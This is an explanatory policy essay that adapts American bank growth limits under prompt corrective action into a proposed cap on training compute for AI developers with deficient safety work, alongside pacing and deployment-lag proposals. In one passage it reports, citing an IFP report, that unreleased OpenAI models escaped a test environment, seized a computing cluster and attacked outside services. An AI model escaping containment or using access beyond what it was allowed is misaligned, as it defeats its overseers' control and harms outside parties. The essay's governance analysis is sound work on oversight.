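# Caps on an AI developer's training compute, modelled on growth limits for weak banks

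## How the growth of weak banks is limited, and what training compute is

Prompt corrective action is a set of American banking rules, in force since 1992, that place predetermined restrictions on a bank as its capital falls. Under one rule, a bank with too little capital may not let its assets grow from one quarter to the next unless it meets conditions that tie growth to recovery. A regulator could in principle apply a similar rule to an AI developer. If it found the developer's safety or security work deficient, it could impose a compute cap, which limits the computing that the developer puts into training new models, until the developer had fixed the fault.

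### Bank capital and the five categories

A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities. The bank funds most of them with borrowed money, chiefly deposits, and the rest with its owners' money, which is what shareholders paid in plus the profits the bank has kept. The owners' part is the bank's capital. It is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, not a reserve of cash. When loans go bad, capital shrinks, so the owners take the loss first. Losses reach the depositors, or whoever insures them, only once the capital is gone.

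A bank with capital of 5 and assets of 100 has a capital ratio of 5%. If it takes in 25 of new deposits and lends them out, its assets rise to 125 and the ratio falls to 4%, even though nobody has lost any money. A smaller proportional loss on its loans would then wipe out the owners. If the bank instead holds its assets at 100, earns a profit of 1 and uses it to pay off debt, its capital rises to 6 and the ratio to 6%. The ratio falls whenever assets grow faster than capital, so a limit on growth can repair it without anyone putting in new money, provided the bank is making a profit.

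Regulators use several ratios of this kind. The leverage ratio divides capital by average total assets, much as in the example. The risk-based ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which an ordinary business loan counts in full and a safe government bond for little or nothing. They also differ in what they accept as capital: common equity tier 1 is the narrowest class, mainly ordinary shares and retained profit, and total capital is the broadest. For national banks, the thresholds stand in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), here as of June 2026:

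| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
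| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | | | |

A bank counts as adequately capitalized only if it passes every measure; otherwise it is undercapitalized. (The largest banks face an extra leverage test, and a bank under a formal order to hold a specific level of capital cannot count as well capitalized, whatever its ratios.) On leverage alone, the bank in the example began at the bottom edge of "well capitalized", and its rapid lending took it to the bottom edge of "adequately capitalized", since exactly 4% still passes. One more unit of lending would lower its ratio to 3.97% and make it subject to the restrictions.

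Several of those restrictions are automatic. Even a healthy bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. For the banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory and discretionary supervisory actions under section 38* attaches the rest "immediately" once a bank has notice that it is undercapitalized. From that moment:

- the regulator must monitor the bank closely;
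- the bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital;
- the limit on asset growth applies;
- the bank needs approval before it buys another company, opens a branch or enters a new line of business.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a national bank counts as notified on the day its quarterly financial report is due, even without a letter.

The regulator has less discretion as a bank's capital falls further. A significantly undercapitalized bank may not pay bonuses to its senior executives, or raise their pay, without permission. Under the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section, the regulator must also take at least one step from a list, with a presumption in favor of three: making the bank raise capital or merge, restricting its dealings with affiliates, and limiting the interest it pays on deposits. Within about 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalized, the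 regulator must put it into receivership or conservatorship, in which an outside official takes it over. The regulator may take another course only if it documents why that would be better and gets the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

Supervisors kept some discretion under these rules. Congress let the agencies set most of the thresholds. An agency that finds a bank in an unsafe or unsound condition can also, after a hearing, apply some of the restrictions one category early, whatever the bank's capital ratios. Pike and Thomson (1992), in *FDICIA's Prompt Corrective Action Provisions*, quote a Senate lawyer's remark that the act "neither ended nor sought to end regulatory discretion".

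### The limit on asset growth

The growth rule itself is short. It is at 12 U.S.C. 1831o(e)(3) in the U.S. Code, and it compares two averages. To get a bank's average total assets for a quarter, one adds up its total assets at the close of each business day and divides by the number of business days. (Regulators may let some banks with less than $300 million in assets use weekly figures.) An undercapitalized bank may not let this quarter's average exceed last quarter's unless three things are all true:

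1. The regulator has accepted the bank's capital restoration plan.
2. Any increase in assets is consistent with that plan.
3. The bank's ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising during the quarter, fast enough for the bank to become adequately capitalized within a reasonable time.

The statute joins the three conditions with "and", so a bank must meet all of them. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, paraphrases them with "or", which would make the rule much looser, but the statute is binding.

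This limit is conditional rather than a flat freeze, and the conditions matter for anyone who wants to copy it. An undercapitalized bank might have 3.5 of capital on 100 of assets and retain profits of 0.25 a quarter. If its assets stay flat, its capital ratio gets back to 4% in two quarters. If its assets grow by 2% a quarter, the ratio still rises to about 3.7%, then 3.8%, then just over 4% in the third quarter. A regulator could accept such a plan. But if assets grew by 8% in the first quarter, the ratio would drop to under 3.5%, and the plan would fail the third condition whatever it promised.

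Until the regulator accepts a plan, the bank cannot meet the first condition, so the rule works as a freeze. A bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan and the regulator generally has 60 to respond, so the freeze might last three and a half months even if both meet their deadlines. The plan must state the steps the bank will take, the capital it will reach in each year, and the kinds and levels of business it will do. The regulator may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic, it is likely to succeed, and it would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will comply, but the company's liability is at most 5% of the bank's assets. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

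A bank cannot satisfy the rule by selling assets on the last day of the quarter and buying them back the next morning, because one day barely changes a quarterly average. The baseline is always the previous quarter's average, so for a bank without an accepted plan, the ceiling can fall but not rise. If the bank shrinks from 100 to 90 and stays there for a quarter, its new ceiling is 90.

A bank that submits no acceptable plan, or materially fails to carry one out, becomes subject to the provisions for significantly undercapitalized banks. The regulator may then impose a tighter growth limit or order the bank to shrink. An asset cap, such as the one the Federal Reserve placed on Wells Fargo, is a separate measure. It is a fixed ceiling set by an enforcement order and need not be related to capital.

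### Why Congress wrote the rule

The rule came out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply at the end of the 1970s, thrifts had to pay more on deposits than they earned on old mortgages. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, the industry's tangible net worth (capital excluding intangibles such as goodwill) fell from 5.3% of assets in 1980 to 0.5% in 1982. By then, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by that measure.

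A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurance fund had $6.3 billion. The regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, waited instead. It had already cut the capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 4% and then 3%, and it loosened the accounting rules so that weak thrifts could report capital they did not really have. The FDIC puts the eventual cost of the crisis at about $160 billion.

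The thrifts used the extra time to grow. Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis* reports that the industry's assets rose by 56% between 1982 and 1985, compared with 24% at banks. Insolvent "zombie" thrifts offered ever higher interest rates to attract deposits, then put the money into ever riskier projects. Congress had raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 an account, so depositors had little reason to check how their money was used.

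A toy example shows why this made sense for the owners. A thrift with no capital left takes in 50 of new insured deposits and puts them into a project that will either make 10 or lose 15, with equal odds. The project loses 2.5 on average, but the owners keep the 10 if it succeeds and have nothing left to lose if it fails. On average, the bet is therefore worth 5 to them and costs the insurer 7.5. Doubling the bet doubles its value to the owners. A growth limit helps because the thrift cannot keep raising the stake without new deposits. It can still swap its existing assets for riskier ones, which is presumably part of why the law also restricts new lines of business and the riskiness of the recovery plan.

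The Treasury made the same argument about banks in 1991, saying that those near insolvency have "less and less to lose" from high-risk strategies. Gilbert (1992), who quotes the passage in *The Effects of Legislating Prompt Corrective Action on the Bank Insurance Fund*, was wary of how far the argument applied to commercial banks. Most of the evidence that weak institutions took on more risk came from thrifts, and commercial bank supervisors may have been better at restraining weak banks.

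Regulators were the other half of the problem. In May 1987 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of waiting. Its report, *Thrift Industry* (1987), followed the 222 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982 under ordinary accounting rules (a laxer test than the FDIC's, hence the smaller number). By September 1986, after interest rates had fallen for a time and the economy had begun to recover, 65 of them had positive net worth, 77 had ceased to exist, and 80 were still insolvent. Other thrifts had become insolvent in the meantime, doubling the total to 445. The GAO did not think the original decision to wait had been unreasonable, since high interest rates had caused the insolvencies and rates do come down. But by 1987 the cause was bad loans, which tend to stay bad, and the regulator was waiting because the insurance fund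 could not afford anything else.

In late 1984 the Bank Board introduced rules to curb rapid growth by thrifts with low net worth. According to the FDIC, these rules could help prevent future abuses but could not undo losses that thrifts had already taken on. The Board also had to wait until a thrift was insolvent under the Board's own lenient accounting rules before it could act.

Pike and Thomson draw on the economist Edward Kane to explain why regulators delay intervening even though delay raises the cost. Kane argued that regulators are supposed to act for taxpayers but also answer to politicians and have interests of their own, which makes delay attractive. One estimate that Pike and Thomson cite put the added cost of late intervention at $66 billion, for thrifts that closed from 1980 through 1990 or looked likely to close afterwards. Bank regulators were lenient too. The GAO's *Bank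 Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet capital standards, and in about half of them supervision had neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes. In 1988, the economists George Benston and George Kaufman had proposed tying the regulator's response directly to the bank's financial condition. Congress adopted a version of their idea, so the law limits both a weak bank's growth and the regulator's freedom to delay.

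Congress later set a similar conditional limit for undercapitalized credit unions in the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section for credit unions, though the wording there is that a credit union may not "generally" let its average assets increase. In 2008 Congress added a nearly word-for-word copy of the bank rule for the housing finance enterprises, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and for the Federal Home Loan Banks, in the U.S. Code's *Supervisory actions applicable to undercapitalized regulated entities*.

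### What a compute cap would count

Total assets are a handy thing to limit, because a bank already adds them up in dollars at the end of every day. The nearest thing that an AI developer has is computation. A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers. Training is the process of adjusting them, over and over, until the model performs well. Each adjustment takes a vast quantity of arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into making the model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (Confusingly, FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and not the size of a job.)

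By a standard rule of thumb, training the most common kind of language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros.

Inference is running the finished model. It takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run used as much compute as 30 billion such answers, which a service giving a billion answers a day would produce in a month. The distinction matters for a cap because a developer could, in principle, stop scaling up its training and still serve its customers, much as an undercapitalized bank still serves its depositors.

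The line between training and inference is blurry in practice. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and is then trained to favor those that scored well. The chips run inference to produce the attempts, but the purpose is to train the model. Developers also run existing models to write training data for new ones, and use computing for experiments that never become a product. The broader term "capabilities compute" covers all the computing used to make models more capable. A cap on training runs alone would leave some of this computing uncapped.

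Regulators already use the narrower measure. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, supports it on the grounds that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The paper argues for using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and warns against using thresholds alone to decide what a developer must do about the risk. A cap on a weak developer would instead limit compute in response to a finding about safety, for which nobody has an equivalent of the capital ratio. The paper's reasons for measuring compute would still apply, but they don't establish whether limiting it would make a weak developer safer.

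One complication with no close parallel in banking is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, through better model designs, data and training methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date.

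Suppose reaching a certain test score takes 100 units of training compute at the start of a year and, because methods improve, only 25 a year later, a fourfold gain in efficiency. If a regulator had frozen a developer's training runs at 100 units for that year, its runs would now be worth 400 units of effective compute. That figure depends on the choice of test, since methods that help a lot with one task may do little for another. A bank that retains its profit while its assets are frozen for a year ends up with more capital to absorb losses, whereas a developer that uses better algorithms while its compute is frozen ends up with a more capable model, and its safety work may be no better than when the freeze began.

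## The case for capping a weak developer's compute

To make a more capable model, a developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Supporters of compute limits argue that a government can realistically restrict only the computing power, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard reasons. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large building that uses a lot of power, which is hard to hide. An inspector can count the chips and look up how fast they are. Whoever holds the chips can deny a user access, and while one developer is using a chip nobody else can. The supply also depends on very few companies. When the paper came out, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML built. Algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone can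 copy a published one for almost nothing. Civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do about where researchers work.

A limit also works better if a developer can tell in advance whether a plan would break it, and developers can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount of compute, and its split between training and inference, among the things that inspectors could check now or in the near future. (Checking a company that is trying to cheat is harder.)

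*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulating a model only once it is finished would often be too late. A single copy needs little compute to run, so copies are hard to find, and thieves won't follow the rules for using the model. A model can also do damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026, according to an August report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

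IFP worries that models may improve faster than the company's methods for monitoring and controlling them. A compute cap slows the improvement, which gives the safety work time to catch up. The main advantage over shutting the company down is that it can use the freed chips to serve customers, so it still has revenue, or to do safety research, some of which needs a lot of compute.

A cap could also improve a weak developer's incentives. A company that skimps on safety can put more people and chips into its next model. Under a cap, it couldn't expand its training until it had fixed its safety problems, so researchers who wanted more compute would have a reason to care about the safety team's progress. Similarly, the bank rule requires a weak bank to rebuild its capital before it can grow.

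### Limits on growth, 2023 to 2025

The idea of limiting compute growth came partly from the industry. In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the leading developers might one day need to agree on how fast the compute behind their new models could grow. He gave no figure or date, and he was describing an agreement among those developers rather than a penalty for one of them.

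Three months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) moved the limit from compute to capability. Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the leading efforts could agree to limit how much frontier AI's capability grows each year, backed by a new international organization. A capability limit covers better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. But somebody has to decide how to measure capability, and a developer might not know how capable a model is until after training it.

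But Altman also argued that reaching advanced AI sooner would make for a slower, safer transition, because there would be "less of a compute overhang", as quoted in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. An overhang is a stock of cheap, plentiful computing that developers could suddenly use for AI. The article objects that Altman later set out to get far more chips made, which would presumably enlarge that stock.

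Some people working on AI policy did put a number on the growth rate in 2023. They called it the "0.2 OOMs/year" target, where an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Training runs could grow by a factor of 10^0.2 a year, about 58%, which doubles them every 18 months. The model was the climate movement's 2°C target: a shared figure for governments and companies to aim at, with the enforcement to come later. In year Y, the largest permitted training run would be

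10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP.

The starting point mattered more than the growth rate. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The formula gives a ceiling of 1.6 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2029, so nobody could have trained another model of that size until six years after GPT-4's release, which would have left OpenAI ahead of everyone else. The bank rule avoids this problem by using each bank's own previous quarter as the baseline.

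Others wanted a fixed ceiling. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would ban developing AI systems above a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. *Keep the Future Human* adds that a cap could be enforced through chips that run only a licensed amount of training or inference before needing new permission. By November 2025 OpenAI had returned to the subject, though in vaguer terms. Its *AI progress and recommendations* raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it nears systems capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

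### Minimum shares and compute reallocation

In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay the arrival of AI of a given capability. Unlike a pause, pacing lets development continue. The letter didn't say how to do this, and in November Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice.

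The most detailed answers have come from a small forecasting group. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered the government several options, one of which was to set minimum shares for two uses of a company's compute:

- at least 70%, for example, would go to running models for outside customers;
- at least 25%, for example, would go to safety research whose code and results the company publishes.

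That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The group assumed that the safety research would also improve capabilities, contributing the equivalent of roughly another 5%.

Safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, because many projects mix the two and a regulator knows less about the work than the company does. The August plan therefore requires publication, which the regulator can check more easily. A company that used its safety allocation for capabilities research would pay for all the computing and hand the results to its competitors. However, a company might keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments for fear of leaking them, which would make the experiments less relevant. For this reason, the AI Futures Project suggested starting with a minimum of about 5%, allowing some redactions, and raising the share once the arrangement seemed to work.

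A company could also get around the customer minimum by selling computing to an outside firm, having that firm use it to generate training data, and buying the data back. Or it could train on its own customers' conversations. The group said companies should agree to do neither.

In November 2026 two of the group's members, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed limiting the capabilities work directly. Under their plan, a company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them. They call this verified compute allocation disclosure. The company then shifts computing away from capabilities work, in the broad sense that includes experiments and data generation as well as training. They illustrate the shift with an imaginary company:

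| Use of the company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 2% before, and 1% after, is customer traffic that feeds back into training. The plan's website counts it as capabilities work, which brings that total to 66% before and 20% after. The policy Larsen and Dean recommend differs slightly from this illustration. They suggest a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, and roughly estimate that it would delay an explosive phase of AI progress by a year.

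In the example, the computing that serves customers rises by a factor of 2.7. The company would be paying for those chips whether or not customers wanted them, so it might have to cut prices, perhaps steeply, to keep them in use. Customers would benefit, but a company that "keeps serving customers" could still earn much less profit per chip.

### From all leading developers to one weak developer

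These plans would bind every leading developer, careful or not. The AI Futures Project considers this a strength. It argues that if a compute limit applied equally to all frontier companies, a government couldn't use it to punish one it disliked, whereas a regime based on judgments about each company's risk would be easier to abuse. A cap on a weak developer lacks that protection because it depends on such a judgment.

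Some proposals come close to the banking idea from other directions:

- In June 2026 the blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposed a yearly cap on each company's research compute, with a higher cap for a company whose safety case (its structured argument that it can manage the risk) wins approval. Everyone starts under the cap, and good safety work loosens it.
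- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky frontier systems. That is closer to a license than to a growth limit.
- ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would have developers spend a quarter of their compute on safety once models reach a certain score on a capability index. The trigger is how capable the models are, not whether a developer has done anything wrong.
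- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had commitments to pause in its 2023 safety policy. A 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*.

Mehta's own proposal borrows the most from banking. It scores a model by multiplying its effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many users and systems it can reach. A model with 10²⁶ FLOP, an autonomy factor of 0.5 and a reach factor of 0.2 would score 10²⁵. A high score, or poor results on tests of the model's behavior, leads to tighter controls, such as network isolation, restrictions on the tools the model can use, more audits and slower deployment. But none of these controls limits how much compute a developer may use to train its next model.

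Nobody seems to have proposed a compute cap that applies only to a developer whose safety work a regulator has found deficient, so the version discussed here is adapted from bank regulation. Its clear advantage over a general cap is that it wouldn't slow careful companies down along with careless ones. One of IFP's criteria for a good pacing policy is that it doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and a selective cap would favor those companies.

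A selective cap might barely slow the frontier as a whole and instead change which developers lead it. If a weak developer rents fewer chips, the cloud provider can rent them to somebody else, quite possibly a rival. Similarly, when a weak bank stops taking deposits, the money tends to end up at stronger banks, which suits the insurer well. The shift is just as useful in AI as long as the rivals really are safer. A selective cap would do little for someone who thinks that no developer is ready for the next generation of models.

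### The bank rule rewritten for a developer

The bank statute, U.S. Code section 1831o, provides most of the structure for a compute cap, and Congress has already copied its growth limit for the housing finance enterprises. A version for AI, using the same clause numbers, might read as follows.

| Clause | For a bank | For a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any insured bank below the minimum on any capital measure | Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and is below the minimum on any safety or security measure |
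| Monitoring, (e)(1) | The regulator watches the bank and periodically reviews whether the restrictions are working | The regulator watches safety results and audited compute reports, and reviews whether the cap is working |
| Recovery plan, (e)(2) | Steps to take, capital to reach each year, kinds of business to do | Faults to fix, tests to pass by set dates, models to train in the meantime |
| Guarantee, (e)(2) | A controlling company backs the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets | A parent company backs the plan and supplies no computing outside it |
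| Growth limit, (e)(3) | No rise in average total assets without an accepted plan and a recovering capital ratio | No rise in average capabilities compute without an accepted plan and improving safety results |
| Approvals, (e)(4) | Acquisitions, new branches, new lines of business | Acquisitions of other developers, new training clusters, new classes of model |
| Tighter limits, (f)(2)(D) | Slower growth, or an order to shrink | Slower growth, or an order to cut capabilities compute |

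The floor is set at 10²⁶, which has become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The bank rule has no such floor because even a small bank can cost the insurance fund money, whereas a small AI developer working far behind the frontier presumably adds little to the danger from models already available.

The growth limit itself might read:

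> A weak developer's average daily capabilities compute in any quarter may not exceed the previous quarter's average unless (A) the regulator has accepted the developer's safety restoration plan, (B) the increase fits the plan, and (C) the developer's safety results are improving quickly enough to meet the required standard within a reasonable time.

Clauses A and B carry over to AI developers without much trouble. The analogy is weakest at clause C, though this is easy to miss. Assets are the denominator of a bank's capital ratio, but compute isn't the denominator of any comparable ratio. A regulator could invent one, such as safety compute divided by capabilities compute, but it would measure inputs rather than results, and a developer could satisfy it with useless experiments. Mehta makes much the same point about bank analogies in general, arguing that capability isn't a conserved quantity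 on a balance sheet, so an auditor has no accounting identity to check.

The guarantee also needs changing. It makes a bank's parent company pay if the bank breaks its plan, but a developer's parent may also own the data centers. The developer could avoid the cap by moving its training to the parent or to a new subsidiary. felipecalerof raises this problem for any company-level cap. The usual answer is to add up the compute of all related companies.

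Another of the bank regulator's powers may suit AI better than the growth limit. Under clause (f)(2)(E), the regulator can make a bank "alter, reduce, or terminate" any activity that poses excessive risk. An AI regulator with a similar power could order a developer to stop letting unreleased models run experiments unsupervised, without limiting its compute.

### What the cap could limit

The draft caps capabilities compute as an amount. A regulator could choose something else, and the main alternatives fail in different ways.

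The largest training run is the easiest to define. A single job on thousands of chips is hard to disguise as customer service, and limiting its size directly limits how far a developer can get by scaling up. But felipecalerof puts the final training run at only about 10% of a developer's research compute, a figure that rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. A cap on the largest run would not restrict the other 90%, most of which goes on experiments and data, where developers find better algorithms. felipecalerof uses this cap only as a backstop, to stop a company from putting its whole research allowance into one run.

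A regulator could add up all the training compute that a developer uses in a quarter, which is the closest match to the bank rule's quarterly average of total assets. But training compute is uneven across quarters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that the few companies capable of frontier training runs do them only once or twice a year. Suppose a developer uses 90 units of compute a quarter on experiments and data, and 40 more on one big run every fourth quarter. If the regulator counts only final-run compute, the quarterly totals are 0, 0, 0 and 40. A freeze imposed in the third quarter would set the baseline at zero, so the developer couldn't do any final runs, while a freeze imposed in the fourth would set it at 40 and hardly matter for a year. If the regulator counts total capabilities compute, the totals are 90, 90, 90 and 130, which is much smoother.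 Under a freeze at 90, the developer could still do the big run by cutting its experiments and data work to 50 units that quarter.

Larsen and Dean would cap the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities work. That share covers nearly everything that matters, but capping it doesn't limit the amount of work. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% would immediately reduce capabilities work by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total computing then grew by the same factor, capabilities work would return to its original level without breaking the cap. This suits a policy meant to slow everyone for a while and still let them expand, but it is a poor substitute for the bank rule's freeze. It would also affect companies unevenly, since a research company with few customers might have to leave most of its chips idle.

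Installed chips are easiest to count because they are physical objects in fixed places. But in Larsen and Dean's example, a company whose chip count was frozen could stop serving customers and move the 19% of its compute used for that to capabilities work. Capabilities work's share would grow from 66% to 85%, a 29% increase. The limit would then do the most harm to serving customers, the activity it is supposed to spare. Many developers also rent their chips, so the regulator would have to count the chips they use rather than the ones they own.

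That leaves a quarterly limit on capabilities compute as the best main limit, with a separate ceiling on the largest run. This option also depends the most on honest classification of compute. If the rule counted hours of chip time, a developer could get around a freeze by swapping old chips for faster ones. Larsen and Dean would adjust the hours for chip quality, while felipecalerof would count operations, including those in failed runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A quarterly total fits that approach better than a limit on single runs because it applies to the developer as a whole.

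### What a one-year freeze would cost

If a bank's assets stay frozen for a year while rivals of the same size grow by 6%, it ends the year about 6% behind them. It has lost some business, but it can recover.

AI developers grow far faster than banks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. It also gives a total increase of 350 million times over 13 years, which is about 4.5 times a year. If a developer starts level with its rivals and its compute is frozen for a year, it ends up with a quarter of their training compute at fourfold growth, or a fifth at fivefold growth.

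A bank would have to stay frozen for about 24 years to fall behind by a factor of four, while a frozen developer falls 6% behind in about 15 days. Paperwork delays would therefore hurt a developer much more. A bank's plan can take three and a half months to be ready and accepted. In that time, a frozen bank's rivals would gain less than 2% on it, but a frozen developer's rivals would grow by half. To keep the rivals' gain under 15%, the whole process would have to finish within about five weeks, which isn't long to judge whether a company can fix its safety work.

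The gap in what the models can do would be smaller than these gaps in compute, because the frozen developer could keep improving its algorithms. But a leading developer could plausibly lose its position in the market after a one-year freeze. A regulator who thinks a freeze might ruin a company may put off imposing one, even though some people would say that losing market position is the point of the penalty. Prompt corrective action was meant to prevent such delays.

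A slower permitted rate would be less drastic. If rivals keep quadrupling their training compute each year, a developer that starts level with them would fare like this:

| Permitted growth per year | Share of rivals' compute after one year | After two years | Months behind after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6% | 12 |
| 58% (the "0.2 OOMs" rate) | 40% | 16% | 8 |
| Doubling | 50% | 25% | 6 |
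| Tripling | 75% | 56% | 2.5 |

Compute that doubles once a year grows by about 19% a quarter. A regulator could make that the default limit for a weak developer and reserve a complete freeze for one that fails to produce an acceptable plan. This reverses the bank rule, under which a weak bank starts out frozen and has to earn permission to grow.

Leniency is not the only reason to slow a developer's growth rather than freeze it. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that holds generally, a safety team limited to last year's model may have trouble finding the faults that matter in next year's. felipecalerof adds that nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most useful, so a rate that the regulator can raise or lower is safer than a stop that might come too early. Slower growth also leaves the developer with less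 catching up to do when the cap ends. After a one-year freeze, it would have to quadruple its compute all at once to rejoin its rivals, but after a year of doubling, it would only have to double again.

Whether to slow the growth of a developer's compute or pause it completely probably depends on the developer's fault. felipecalerof allows that a complete pause could be better where the harm arrives suddenly as capability rises. A pause is probably also better if a developer can't keep thieves from copying its models, because every improvement gives them something better to steal, however slowly the improvements come. The pause would last until the developer had fixed its security. But a developer that tests its models badly may need a somewhat better model to learn to test well.

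## The case for other restraints, or for none

A compute cap gives a developer's researchers less computing to work with, whether the developer's fault is that it can't keep thieves out or that it tests its models badly. Several people who want AI development to slow down would rather restrict the new models. Leicht, who also favors slowing down, distinguishes input limits, such as a compute cap, from safety gates, which a developer has to pass before going further, and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht would use all three in sequence. Other people don't think a government should slow down a single developer at all.

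### Waiting periods and freezes

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law to keep this process from getting out of control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts uses such as writing code to filter data, but thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors with no human intervening or even understanding. He suggests separating the two with a waiting period. According to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a developer with a significantly more capable new model couldn't use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

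Such a wait is also called a deployment lag. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), define an X-month lag in two ways. Under the first, a developer may do AI research only with models that are at least X months old. Under the second, it may use only models no more capable than the ones it had trained X months earlier. The choice matters if the rule binds only one developer, because the first, looser definition would let a developer that had fallen behind use a rival's older model, even if that model was better than any of its own. A freeze instead bars any model above a set capability level from helping with AI research, however old the model gets.

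The attraction of a lag is that it leaves training and customers alone and weakens only the feedback by which better models speed up research. A simple model shows how. Suppose research speed is proportional to the capability of the best model that the researchers may use, so that capability grows exponentially. If capability would double every T₀ days with no wait, a wait of L days stretches the doubling time to T, where

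T = T₀ × 2^(L/T).

If researchers must wait L days before using a new model, the one they use is weaker than the newest by a factor of 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time with the wait in place, and progress slows by that factor. A 60-day wait would lengthen a doubling time of 200 days to about 238, and one of 30 days to 60. A compute cap that halved the speed of research would lengthen them to 400 and 60. A short wait therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a much larger one if it speeds up, whereas a cap slows progress immediately. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating.

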